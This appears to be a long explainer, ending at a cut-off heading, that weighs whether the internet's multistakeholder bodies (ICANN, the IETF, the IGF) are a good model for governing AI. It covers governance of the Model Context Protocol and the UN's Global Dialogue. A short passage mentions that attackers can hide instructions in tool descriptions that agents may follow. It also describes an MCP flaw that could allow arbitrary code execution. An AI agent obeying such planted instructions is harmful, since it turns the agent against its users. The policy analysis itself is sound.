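# Is multistakeholder internet governance a good model for governing AI?

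## How ICANN, the IETF and the IGF work, and why anyone follows them

Multistakeholder internet governance means setting the internet's rules in bodies where companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments all take part. Some AI companies, internet institutions and academics want to govern artificial intelligence the same way. Many governments would rather have states decide through the United Nations, some AI safety advocates want binding treaties with inspection, and the United States rejects global governance of AI altogether. The dispute has practical stakes because new bodies are already forming. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, over American objections, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a review from the registry for Germany's .de domain. Whether the internet is a good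 precedent depends first on what its institutions do and why most people follow them when they could ignore them.

Under multistakeholder governance, companies, technical experts, civil society and governments all help make or discuss rules, and governments do not decide alone. Under multilateral governance, states decide by treaty, vote or consensus and at most consult everyone else.

The word "multistakeholder" covers two different arrangements. At NETmundial, a conference that Brazil hosted in 2014, speakers queued in separate lines for government, business and civil society, and the lines took turns at the microphone. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025), Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor and a veteran of these meetings, describes this as a real attempt at equal status. Governments had agreed to a different arrangement nine years earlier at the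 UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). Its *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) defines internet governance as work that governments, the private sector and civil society do "in their respective roles". Governments kept authority over public policy for themselves, as "the sovereign right of States". They also called for internet management to be "multilateral" in one paragraph and for a "multi-stakeholder approach" in another.

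Mueller thinks the vagueness of the term "multistakeholder" was useful. In a keynote published by his policy group, the Internet Governance Project (2024), he recalled that nobody used the word when the internet's own institutions were forming. They began as self-governance, with engineers taking part as individuals, and people around ICANN's founding spoke of "privatization". The newer term came out of UN summits of the 1990s. The internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005, when governments at WSIS were challenging ICANN's right to make policy. The term let the community defend rule by non-state actors without openly telling states that they had lost power. Mueller argued that anyone can invite a lot of people to a meeting, and that the important question is who makes the decisions and how.

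### ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California non-profit that coordinates domain names and the top level of internet addresses. A name such as example.com has to lead to the same place for everyone, so there must be a single authoritative list of top-level domains (.com, .org, .de) and the organisations that run them. ICANN coordinates that list. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate content.

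Policy at ICANN starts with volunteers in three supporting organisations, one for generic domains such as .com, one for country domains and one for addresses. Advisory committees represent governments and ordinary users. For a new rule on generic domains, staff write an issue report, a working group drafts recommendations, the public comments, the organisation's council votes and ICANN's board decides. The process is slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found participants at ICANN's October 2025 meeting still debating the scope of new policy on domains that scammers register to imitate banks and government agencies, a problem they had been dealing with for years.

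Governments advise ICANN's board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), and the board must give reasons if it departs from their advice. Stricter rules apply when the advice has full consensus, which ICANN's accountability working group defined as general agreement with no formal objection. The board then needs at least 60 percent support to reject the advice, as BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* explains, and must look for a solution that both sides can accept. If that fails, the board may still go against the advice. The GAC has more leverage than any other advisory committee, but far less power than the sovereign authority that states claimed in Tunis would give them.

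ICANN gets its money from fees paid by registries, which run top-level domains, and registrars, which sell names in them. ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026) puts the fees at 25.8 cents per transaction for registries and 20 cents for registrars, and forecasts $165 million in funding for the year that began in July 2026. ICANN therefore depends on fees from the firms its contracts bind, which creates an obvious risk of capture, meaning control of a rule-making body by the interests it is supposed to check.

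Those same contracts are why anyone obeys ICANN. A registrar that wants to sell .com names must sign an agreement with ICANN to be accredited. If it breaks the agreement, ICANN can withdraw the accreditation, and the registrar can no longer register those names for customers. ICANN can enforce its rules through private contract law, without a treaty or statute, because practically the whole world relies on one list.

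Until 2016 the US government backed this system through the Commerce Department, which held the contract for the central registries and supervised ICANN. In 1998 the government had planned to give up this role by September 2000, but it stayed on largely because few people trusted ICANN to answer to anyone else. They had reason for doubt, because ICANN had early on let internet users elect some directors, then abolished the elections after voters chose several of its critics, as Mueller told Hendrix. Two events eventually led the US to withdraw. At a 2012 conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency in which states vote on telecommunications, other governments attacked the US for advocating private governance while keeping control itself. Then in 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed US mass surveillance. The Commerce Department announced in 2014 that it would withdraw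 on condition that new accountability rules were adopted, and its oversight ended in October 2016.

Under those rules, five of ICANN's constituent groups, including the governments' committee, form an "Empowered Community". ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* lists nine powers, among them removing individual directors and recalling the entire board. The community can also start an independent review, and courts that recognise international arbitration can enforce the ruling. By design, no group can use these powers alone.

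For the first few years the community did little except approve directors and let the budget pass (Domain Incite, *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*). But the threat of rejection can be enough. In 2024 the board proposed a bylaw that would have let ICANN switch off its accountability mechanisms in certain circumstances, then prepared to withdraw it when it was clear the community would vote it down (Murphy, 2024, *ICANN to kill auction fund bylaws change*). The requirement for allies can also stop a challenge. A petition against another bylaw change lapsed in June 2026 because no second group supported it (Empowered Community Administration, 2026, *Rejection Process Termination Notice*).

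### The IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force writes protocols, the shared formats and procedures that let machines from different makers exchange data. Its standards include TCP and IP, which move data across the internet, and HTTP, which browsers use to load web pages. It has no members. Anyone may join a working group, participants speak for themselves even when an employer pays them to take part, and governments have no reserved seats (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026).

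IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains this as a test of whether the group has dealt with objections. Suppose one engineer complains that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y is cleaner. Others reply that they already have a lot of working code close to X, and that an untested design might not interoperate. If the chair judges that the group has considered the complaint and found the trade-off worth making, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector is still unhappy, and the objector can appeal. A chair may ask each side to hum to get a sense of the room. Counting heads is the wrong method, because five people with an unanswered technical objection can block a proposal that a hundred support, and a proposal with five supporters may pass over a hundred opponents who have no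 such objection. Resnick wrote the document partly because he worried that more and more IETF decisions had become hard to tell from majority votes.

A nominating committee, rather than an election, chooses the IETF's leaders. Each year it reviews about half the seats on two senior bodies, the steering group that gives standards their final approval and the architecture board that sets long-term technical direction. A lottery picks the committee's ten voting members from volunteers who meet a participation test, such as having attended three of the last five meetings. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* requires that outsiders be able to verify the draw, that no more than two of the ten have the same employer, and that a separate body confirm or reject each name. To start removing a leader, 20 eligible participants can sign a petition, again with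 at most two from any employer. A recall committee, also chosen by lottery, then investigates and can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority.

Nobody has to use the IETF's standards, but market pressure enforces them. If a vendor ships its own incompatible version of TCP, its product can't communicate with everyone else's, and its customers will notice within minutes.

That penalty is severe only when ignoring a standard hurts the firm that ignores it. IPv6, the successor to the internet's original address format, became a standard in 1998 and still serves only about half of users. DNSSEC, which lets computers check that a domain lookup is genuine, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. A company that skips either one stays connected, and the benefit of adopting it depends on whether others do too. Similarly, the web encryption standard was ready in 2000, but in 2017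 half of the most popular websites still did not encrypt by default. Bucknall and colleagues found that free certificates, browser warnings and a US government order covering all federal websites helped to change that. So even a voluntary IETF security standard needed pressure from dominant companies and a state.

### The IGF

The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting on internet policy, open to all groups. It makes no decisions. Governments created it in the Tunis Agenda, and its mandate, which IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF* reproduces, uses verbs such as "discuss" and "facilitate". An advisory group drawn from all the stakeholder groups plans the programme. For the December 2026 meeting in Nairobi, people submitted 728 proposals for workshops and other sessions. The UN Secretary-General appoints the advisory group and can replace it. Participants have no recall procedure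 like the IETF's, and they have little reason to want one because the forum makes no decisions.

IGF organisers publish the main conclusions as "messages". A government that ignored a message against shutting down mobile networks during elections would lose no contract, and its networks would still connect with everyone else's afterwards. Its delegates could return to speak the next year.

The IGF gives its participants access to each other. When the UN made it permanent in December 2025, some states wanted a separate forum for governments only, but they got a governmental track within the IGF instead. The Internet Governance Project reported that supporters hope more officials will now attend and that large technology companies will follow them. Discussions at the forum may well change minds, but they don't give anyone a reason to comply with anything.

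### The record

Defenders of the multistakeholder model point to the internet's growth. In 1988 some 60,000 computers were online, and now billions of people use the network. The Internet Society, a non-profit with close ties to the IETF, told governments ahead of the ITU's November 2026 conference that the model had enabled the internet to thrive. Mueller, who is critical of state control, credits most of that growth to private investment and commercial markets. The institutions can fairly claim the narrower achievement of keeping names unique and machines compatible as the network grew, while keeping some distance from geopolitics. ICANN refused to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine, and Mueller cites this as evidence of neutrality, according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*.

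The best historical evidence for the IETF's way of working is its victory over a rival that states supported. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization and the committee that is now the ITU's standards arm developed a competing set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The European Community, national telephone administrations and even IBM endorsed it. National delegations negotiated complete OSI specifications before anyone had built working versions, whereas the IETF demanded running code first. Each compromise added complexity to OSI, until engineers struggled to make products that worked together. By the early 1990s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP, the system they were supposed to replace. But TCP/IP also had a head start that owed much to the US government. The Defense Department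 paid for its development and permanently switched off the older protocol on its own network on 1 January 1983, three years before the IETF existed.

The record of ICANN's independent reviews is less encouraging. Sophia Bekele, whose company applied to run .africa, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that more than a dozen cases since 2012 show a system that leaves even winners without a remedy. Her company obtained a ruling that the board had violated its own bylaws, but could not then pursue its wider allegations of misconduct in court. Another applicant won its case and $235,000 in fees, but by her account still did not get the domains it wanted. A dispute over .persiangulf ran for eleven years and ended in January 2026 because the claimant company had been defunct since 2018. Bekele is an aggrieved party, and these cases don't fully support her charge that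 ICANN excludes people by design. Still, it is hard to defend a process in which a company can win without getting what it sought, particularly when a single case can cost millions of dollars in legal fees.

A worse failure came at AFRINIC, which allocates internet addresses in Africa and is one of five regional registries. After a run of management errors, it fell into a series of lawsuits with Cloud Innovation, whose Hong Kong owner it was fighting over the alleged misuse of address blocks. The litigation left AFRINIC without a board, which showed that one company's lawsuits in one country could paralyse the address registry of a continent. AFRINIC has since recovered and elected a new board, which in August 2026 named Mike Silber, a former ICANN director, as chief executive from January 2027. Both the African Union and the government of Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based, intervened in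 the crisis, according to Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who wrote DENIC's review. That makes it difficult to accept his conclusion that the recovery proves the community can manage a crisis without outside interference.

Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of IETF contributors wrote 32 to 42 percent of its drafts, according to an analysis that Bucknall and colleagues cite. Critics allege corporate capture, because large companies pay engineers to take part full time "as individuals". The figure alone cannot show whether they are right, since a few people do most of the work in almost any volunteer body. The two-per-employer limit protects the choice of leaders but doesn't affect who writes the drafts. However, companies want their products to interoperate, so the company engineers in a standards body are mostly working towards something the public also wants. The same concentration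 would be far more troubling in a body whose job was to restrain those companies.

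## Whether AI resembles what the internet bodies govern

The argument for applying the internet model to AI has four steps:

1. The internet's governing bodies worked.
2. They worked because experts and users coordinated a shared system in the open.
3. AI is a similar system.
4. Therefore similar bodies should govern AI.

The first two steps hold up reasonably well for names and protocols, despite AFRINIC's collapse and the slow spread of IPv6, but the third is much harder to defend.

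Leaders of the internet institutions mostly argue for the first two. Writing about the internet in *Why the UN's Next Decision on Internet Governance Matters for Everyone*, the Internet Society's chief executive, Sally Wentworth (2025), said that with the best expertise from across disciplines and regions "you can solve hard problems". Konstantinos Komaitis (2023), a former senior director at the Internet Society, extended the argument to AI in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*. He argued that AI raises too many questions for any state or company to answer alone. He wanted AI bodies to include the Global South from the start and to give civil society a seat as a check on commercial and political interests.

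Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) give the best academic version of this argument in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They argue that a single global regulator would be premature because nobody knows what the next models will be able to do. They prefer many overlapping forums, like the many routes data can take across the internet. If one forum stalls, others carry on, and governments can see which approaches work. They say the internet shows that "self-organizing stakeholder governance can work in an enduring way". Kerry worked on ICANN's separation from the US government, first as an official and later as a lawyer. He and his co-authors concede that AI involves far more public policy than technical coordination does, and so needs more policymakers involved.

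One weakness of the comparison with data routes is that a company facing several voluntary forums can choose the one with the weakest requirements, whereas a packet reaches the same destination by any route.

### One root, many models

Charles Mok rejects the analogy in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, although he is a trustee of the Internet Society and serves on ICANN's nominating committee. In his account, ICANN grew out of unusually good conditions. The US government wanted to hand over the job, and a community of engineers was ready to take it. Each domain name had to be unique, so registries and registrars could charge for it, and the fees gave ICANN a steady income to support open participation. People then wanted "one world, one Internet". Mok asks whether any sane person today wants "one world, one AI". Most users and governments would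 rather have a choice of models. People tend to associate "internet sovereignty" with shutdowns and fragmentation, but many countries see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy, language and culture.

Mark Datysgeld made the technical argument in a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. Whoever controls the single root list for domain names has power over everyone who uses those names. Language models have no such list. A developer can copy an open model's weights, the numbers set during training, then retrain the model and run it independently. Makers of closed models can't copy each other so easily, but they don't need a common root either, and they compete by being different. An AI developer that ignores a shared rule about its models therefore doesn't risk losing accreditation, as a registrar does, or having a product that can't connect.

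Sophia Bekele, the .africa applicant, read Mok as offering ICANN as a template and published a rebuttal on CircleID. Mok replied on 7 March 2026 that ICANN could not be a model for AI. He wanted to draw a narrower lesson, that ICANN had included civil society from the beginning, however imperfectly, and AI governance had not.

Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP and is now a vice president at Google, is also cautious. "AI and the Internet are not the same thing," he told a 2024 session, according to the transcript in IGF's *From Internet Openness to AI Openness* (2024). He pointed out that companies treat their training material and model designs as proprietary, and he didn't think standardisation was "our friend yet". He made an exception for AI agents that communicate in ordinary language, which could benefit from a more precise common standard because they may misunderstand each other just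 as people do. He wanted regulators to look at particular applications and the risks they pose to users. In the transcript, the moderator, Luca Belli, calls the internet and AI "two different beasts", a phrase often credited to Cerf.

By July 2026 Komaitis had become more doubtful about the comparison too. Democracies and autocracies have long fought over censorship and surveillance online, but the internet's architects gave it a shared aim, that networks should be able to connect. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent aim, because governments can't agree whether to accelerate it, constrain it or spread access to it. Komaitis still thinks companies, engineers and civil society should share responsibility with states. But engineers at the IETF can reach rough consensus on which of two protocols is the better trade-off because they all want the network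 to work. If one participant wants to slow AI down and another wants to win a race, they have no shared goal against which to weigh each other's objections.

It is also unclear why AI companies would take part. At a follow-up session recorded in Digital Watch's *Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), Alejandro Pisanty, a long-standing participant in internet governance, asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves. The year before, he had suggested that governments could scare the companies into talks with academics and rights groups by raising the prospect of harder regulation. He thought something similar had happened in the domain name market. If he is right, a multistakeholder body for AI would need a credible threat of regulation from states before it could work.

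### Whether "AI" is a thing to govern

Milton Mueller objects to the whole idea of AI governance. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that what people call AI is a varied set of applications running on a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, and that the problems people blame on AI came up repeatedly as that system developed. In the published version, he compares five proposals for governing AI with the four parts of the system. He concludes that controlling AI capabilities would require controlling all four, or "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate specific uses instead.

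On this view, AI resembles the internet because the internet is part of AI. But that gives little support to creating an ICANN for AI, since ICANN's role has never included governing computing.

Mueller's policy group, the Internet Governance Project, made the political case against new institutions in June 2026, after Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that every government and computer firm would have to comply with a slowdown or pause, that rival states would not open their hardware and software to inspection, and that nobody could force a powerful state to keep its word. The group had once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what such a body should do but rival states would not commit to it.

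The strongest objection to Mueller is that governments don't need to control all computing to regulate the most capable models. Training such a model has required a large cluster of chips that outsiders can detect, and many proposals rely on this. Kerry and colleagues note that through the end of 2024 only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to build advanced models. A law can therefore define a much narrower target than "AI". The US government has begun to do this with a June 2026 executive order directing agencies to develop a classified test for which systems count as "covered frontier models".

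This objection could weaken with time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer methods could let developers spread frontier-scale training across scattered hardware and so avoid registration and monitoring. For now, Mueller's argument is good against treating everything called AI as one object, but weaker against rules for a handful of the largest developers. His point about rival states applies in both cases. How much control seems proportionate also depends on the danger, which Mueller thinks is small. In *The Myth of AGI*, he attributes fears of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) to three fallacies. Someone who takes those fears seriously would accept more intrusive rules than he does.

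### Protocols for AI agents

The analogy works best for the protocols that connect AI agents to other software. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of agent and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives them one format for every pairing. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Nobody has to use MCP, but it becomes more useful as others adopt it, which is also why TCP/IP spread. The third step of the argument is largely true for these protocols.

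MCP's governance is much less like the internet's. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI, Google and others inside the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The charter caps the top tier of membership at eight, and Amazon's AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold those places. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Second-tier members share one board seat, and the tiers below have none.

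MCP itself has two lead maintainers, who have ultimate authority over the protocol and hold their positions for life. Only they can propose changes to its governance rules, and contributors have no way to remove them. IETF leaders mostly serve two-year terms, and participants can start a recall. MCP's arrangements are unusually closed even for open-source software. At PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, a large enough majority of core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, elect its steering committee.

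Letting a small group control a project may be reasonable while it grows this fast. The group can keep the design coherent and may find it easier to push through security improvements, and anyone who dislikes the result can copy the code and start a rival. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might help security, and they don't allege that anyone has abused it. But they doubt that a rival could succeed, because many of the companies that might back one already support MCP.

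A dispute in April 2026 shows why it matters who makes decisions about MCP. The firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software passes certain start-up commands to a computer's operating system without checking them. An attacker who could alter the configuration might be able to run any code. One proposed fix would have let only verified servers start, but it would have broken every existing server of that type. Anthropic said the protocol had no vulnerability and that developers building on MCP should add the safeguards. That decision may have been sensible, but the developers and users who bear the risk can't remove the people who make such decisions.

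The IETF is now considering its own work on agents. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes a session the IETF held in March 2026 to survey what other organisations were doing. In July the IETF met in Vienna to discuss forming a working group, and the organisers asked in their slides whether it was the right venue. Hayes (2026) reported in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* that participants rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) shows that this show of hands was not binding.

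The IETF could offer MCP's users a wider range of participants. *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao, Liu and Krishnan, 2026) is a proposal from China Mobile, Alibaba Cloud and Cisco, whereas American companies hold all eight top seats at the Agentic AI Foundation. But the IETF would be late with a specification for something people already use, as OSI was when it lost to TCP/IP.

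### What standards bodies can do

Official standards bodies are also working on AI. ISO, which helped develop OSI, runs an AI committee jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The ITU has started on standards for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has so far supported a paper on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act, and a request for comments on agent security.

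Any of them could try to do the IETF's job of specifying how systems connect. ISO and the ITU would bring formal international standing, but they work through national delegations, the method that produced OSI. NIST can move without waiting for other countries. However, one stated aim of its initiative is to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so Chinese companies are unlikely to treat NIST as neutral. Companies may also agree on standards among themselves first. Roxana Radu, another speaker at the 2025 IGF session, said that the AI giants seem to prefer developing their own standards to negotiating global ones.

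Companies have less reason to follow safety standards than interoperability standards. A company follows an interoperability standard because its product is worth less if it can't connect to others. A safety standard may require a company to run expensive tests or delay a release, mostly for other people's benefit. If the company ignores the standard, its product works just as well, at least until something goes wrong. The IETF's work on AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, has the same problem. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025) describes a working group that is developing a way for publishers to state their preferences. A crawler that disregards those preferences can still read the page, so the standard will need support from law, contracts or public pressure.

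ISO, the ITU and NIST can still be useful on safety by agreeing on definitions and tests, which governments and large customers can then write into laws and contracts. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that government agencies could require verification of critical MCP servers, much as the US government required encryption on federal websites. A standard for how an agent proves its identity is also realistic now. But a committee can't standardize a solution that nobody has found, and how to make a model resist manipulation is still mostly a research question. Attackers can hide instructions in the description of a tool, and an agent may follow them. Designers of internet security could at least assume that human gullibility stays about the same from year to year, whereas developers change the models inside agents every few months.

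### Who belongs, who votes and who pays

People often cite two other AI organisations as examples of the multistakeholder approach. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and helped to fund it. Its partners also include universities, civil society groups and media organisations, and its founders planned a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. This is fairly close to multistakeholder governance, although governments are not partners and nobody has to follow its guidance. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. It may be a good place for competitors to share safety information, but it is much less like multistakeholder governance, because only companies that develop frontier models can join and the members fund and run it. The Agentic AI Foundation also falls short,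 since its members are mostly companies and those in the highest-paying tier get most of the votes.

Some civil society groups in the Global South say that multistakeholder AI bodies amount to corporate capture. They argue that participating in these bodies means little when a few companies own the data and computing power. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, an Indian group, made many of the same points at the 2024 IGF session. She said companies can call a model "open" while revealing very little about it. She wanted the public to take part in decisions before harm occurs, as in environmental law, and wanted all countries to share in the gains from AI.

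The industry's position gives the critics some support. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked for a "transparent, multistakeholder approach" at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But CCIA (2026) also asked that the Dialogue produce no negotiated outcomes, consensus text or prescriptive recommendations, and that it leave competition policy and intellectual property to other forums. The group says it worries that conflicting national rules will cut poorer countries off from AI services, which is a fair concern, but companies would also have little to fear from a forum with these limits.

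Defenders of the multistakeholder model reply that handing AI to governments would leave civil society with even less influence. Komaitis complained that the UN's first Dialogue merely consulted civil society. Governments may not stand up to the companies either. Mok thinks that US policy helps companies capture government and that China's government captures the companies, and he sees no room for civil society in either system. Groups from the Global South are divided. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), which includes Research ICT Africa and the Tech Global Institute, promotes multistakeholder principles. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international civil society network, wants both more inclusive decision-making and human rights regulation that holds companies accountable (*Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum*, 2026).

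The reply is a good argument against leaving AI to states alone, but it doesn't justify a body in which eight companies hold nearly all the votes. The Agentic AI Foundation could improve its rules by following the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, which has a separate advisory board for organisations that use its technology but don't sell it. The Agentic AI Foundation could amend its charter to create a similar board, but for its first three years Anthropic, Block or OpenAI could veto the change.

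## How the UN, the United States and China divide authority over AI

Companies wrote the voting rules of the Agentic AI Foundation, whereas governments write the rules at the UN. Governments have opened the UN's new AI meetings to companies, academics and civil society, but they alone decide what the meetings are for and whether they continue.

### From an advisory report to a UN resolution

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. They came from governments, universities, civil society groups and companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them while 118 took part in none. This uneven participation was a strong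 argument for involving the UN, to which nearly every country belongs.

The advisers recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an exchange for technical standards. They also wanted a training network, a global fund for poorer countries, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. One of their principles was that AI governance should be "rooted in adaptive multi-stakeholder collaboration", according to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). They did not recommend an international AI agency, but thought states might later need an institution with the power to monitor and enforce rules if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

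The same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. During the negotiations, Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and other internet pioneers had complained in an open letter that the talks were mostly between states and could lead to more centralised control of the internet. Governments agreed in the final text that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder. For AI, they agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue within the UN, and to let other groups take part in the dialogue. Instead of creating the global fund, they asked for financing options. The Compact therefore leaves internet governance to its existing institutions and puts the AI panel and dialogue under the General Assembly.

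The Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members and reports every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets annually alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) explains that the Dialogue's mandate calls for a multistakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation by the panel and thematic discussions. The Assembly will review the Compact in autumn 2027 and decide then what happens to the panel and the Dialogue, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026).

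### The first Global Dialogue

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Their summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Immediately after the meeting, the co-chairs had reported 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Even 2,200 is a large turnout for a process less than a year old.

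A state and a stakeholder jointly chaired each thematic session, an arrangement closer to the equal speaking queues at NETmundial than to the "respective roles" that governments laid down in Tunis. But the meeting took no decisions and ended with a summary by the two ambassadors, which describes "emerging areas of convergence" and commits nobody to anything. Stakeholders could influence the discussion, but no one, including the governments, could turn it into a rule. This matched the request of CCIA, a technology companies' trade group, for a Dialogue without negotiated outcomes.

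More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions before the UN Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, data and computing power to use and develop AI, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A ministry in a country with few data centres has good reason to put capacity-building first. Still, a body in which only states set the agenda would probably spend less time on safety than one in which all the groups did.

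In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of the research group Digital Futures Lab question the governments' priority. They object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, because it obscures who profits when a risky technology spreads. They also found that speakers seldom named the companies and governments responsible for the harms under discussion, and largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. They credit the organisers for the consultations, in which civil society sent the largest share of submissions and more than half came from Asia and Africa. Their main complaint is that the UN has no authority to turn any of this into enforceable commitments.

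They propose three changes. The first is a formal route for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's findings. The second is regular regional meetings with the mandate and resources to influence its priorities. The co-chairs could start on both, although the regional meetings would need money. The third and hardest change is to set obligations for frontier AI companies, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. States would have to make and enforce those rules, and the United States, which has the most influence over those companies, stayed away.

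Smaller organisations also had practical complaints. Pielemeier and colleagues praised the open consultations but noted that a week before the meeting, only a skeleton agenda was available and groups proposing side events had only just heard whether they had a place. Short notice makes it harder for a rights group in Nairobi to book flights to Geneva than for a large company. At a follow-up session run by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in technology, participants asked the organisers to be more open about how they choose the agenda and use the submissions.

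### Should the IGF govern AI?

The UN already had an open forum that could have hosted this discussion, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). After participants at its 2022 meeting asked for a dedicated group on AI, the IGF launched its Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence in 2023. Anyone can join the network's monthly online meetings. It has published recommendations on liability, labour, the environment and how different countries' AI rules can work together. In 2025 it turned to how the IGF itself could become a central platform for AI governance.

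Pielemeier and colleagues argue that the Dialogue should build directly on the IGF instead of starting again. The forum has run open meetings for two decades, and DENIC counts more than 170 national and regional IGFs through which people can take part without travelling to Geneva. This is a good case for using the IGF to prepare the Dialogue's discussions, but not for letting it govern AI, because the IGF makes no decisions. Giving it that power would probably destroy the openness its supporters value, since governments are more willing to let anyone speak at a forum whose conclusions don't bind them.

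Governments have sent AI to other forums. At WSIS+20, the 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the G77 group of developing countries sought stronger commitments on AI training and technology transfer. The European Union and others wanted to leave AI to the arrangements in the Global Digital Compact. They mostly prevailed, according to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), and the UN's survey of existing AI training will go to the Global Dialogue. The same review made the Internet Governance Forum's mandate permanent.

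Supporters of the multistakeholder model disagree about whether that mandate is good. Rosas (2025) of the Internet Society called it "a significant victory" that lets the forum plan for the long term, in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. Mueller's group, the Internet Governance Project, had wanted the IGF to leave the UN and become independent, like ICANN. It thinks the UN has absorbed the forum and that the review revived an old demand for "enhanced cooperation" among states. The group left open whether the IGF would make the UN more multistakeholder or the UN would make internet governance more multilateral.

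The absorption is a smaller change than it sounds, because the UN already ran the IGF's secretariat and appointed its advisory group before the review. The review added permanence, a promise of stable funding under UN budget rules, and a governmental segment. The segment is the addition to watch, because governments agreed to hold their dialogue with all stakeholders taking part but left the details for later. In a report published in May 2026, an expert group recommended adapting the existing ministerial sessions into a "Government Dialogue" rather than creating a separate track. The worry, as DENIC explains it, is that a separate meeting could eventually turn the IGF into an intergovernmental organisation with a mandate to negotiate. The Internet Governance Project will have been right if ministers start drafting agreed texts in the dialogue.

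The expert group also wanted more "policy-relevant outputs". New policy networks on four subjects, including AI, are meant to produce them. The networks will have few links to the people advising the UN on AI. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, has also co-chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel, but DENIC finds no other internet governance experts among the scientific panel's members. EuroDIG, Europe's regional forum on internet governance, has made a modest and sensible proposal that the scientific panel and the IGF's advisory group exchange non-voting liaisons.

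### The ITU in Doha

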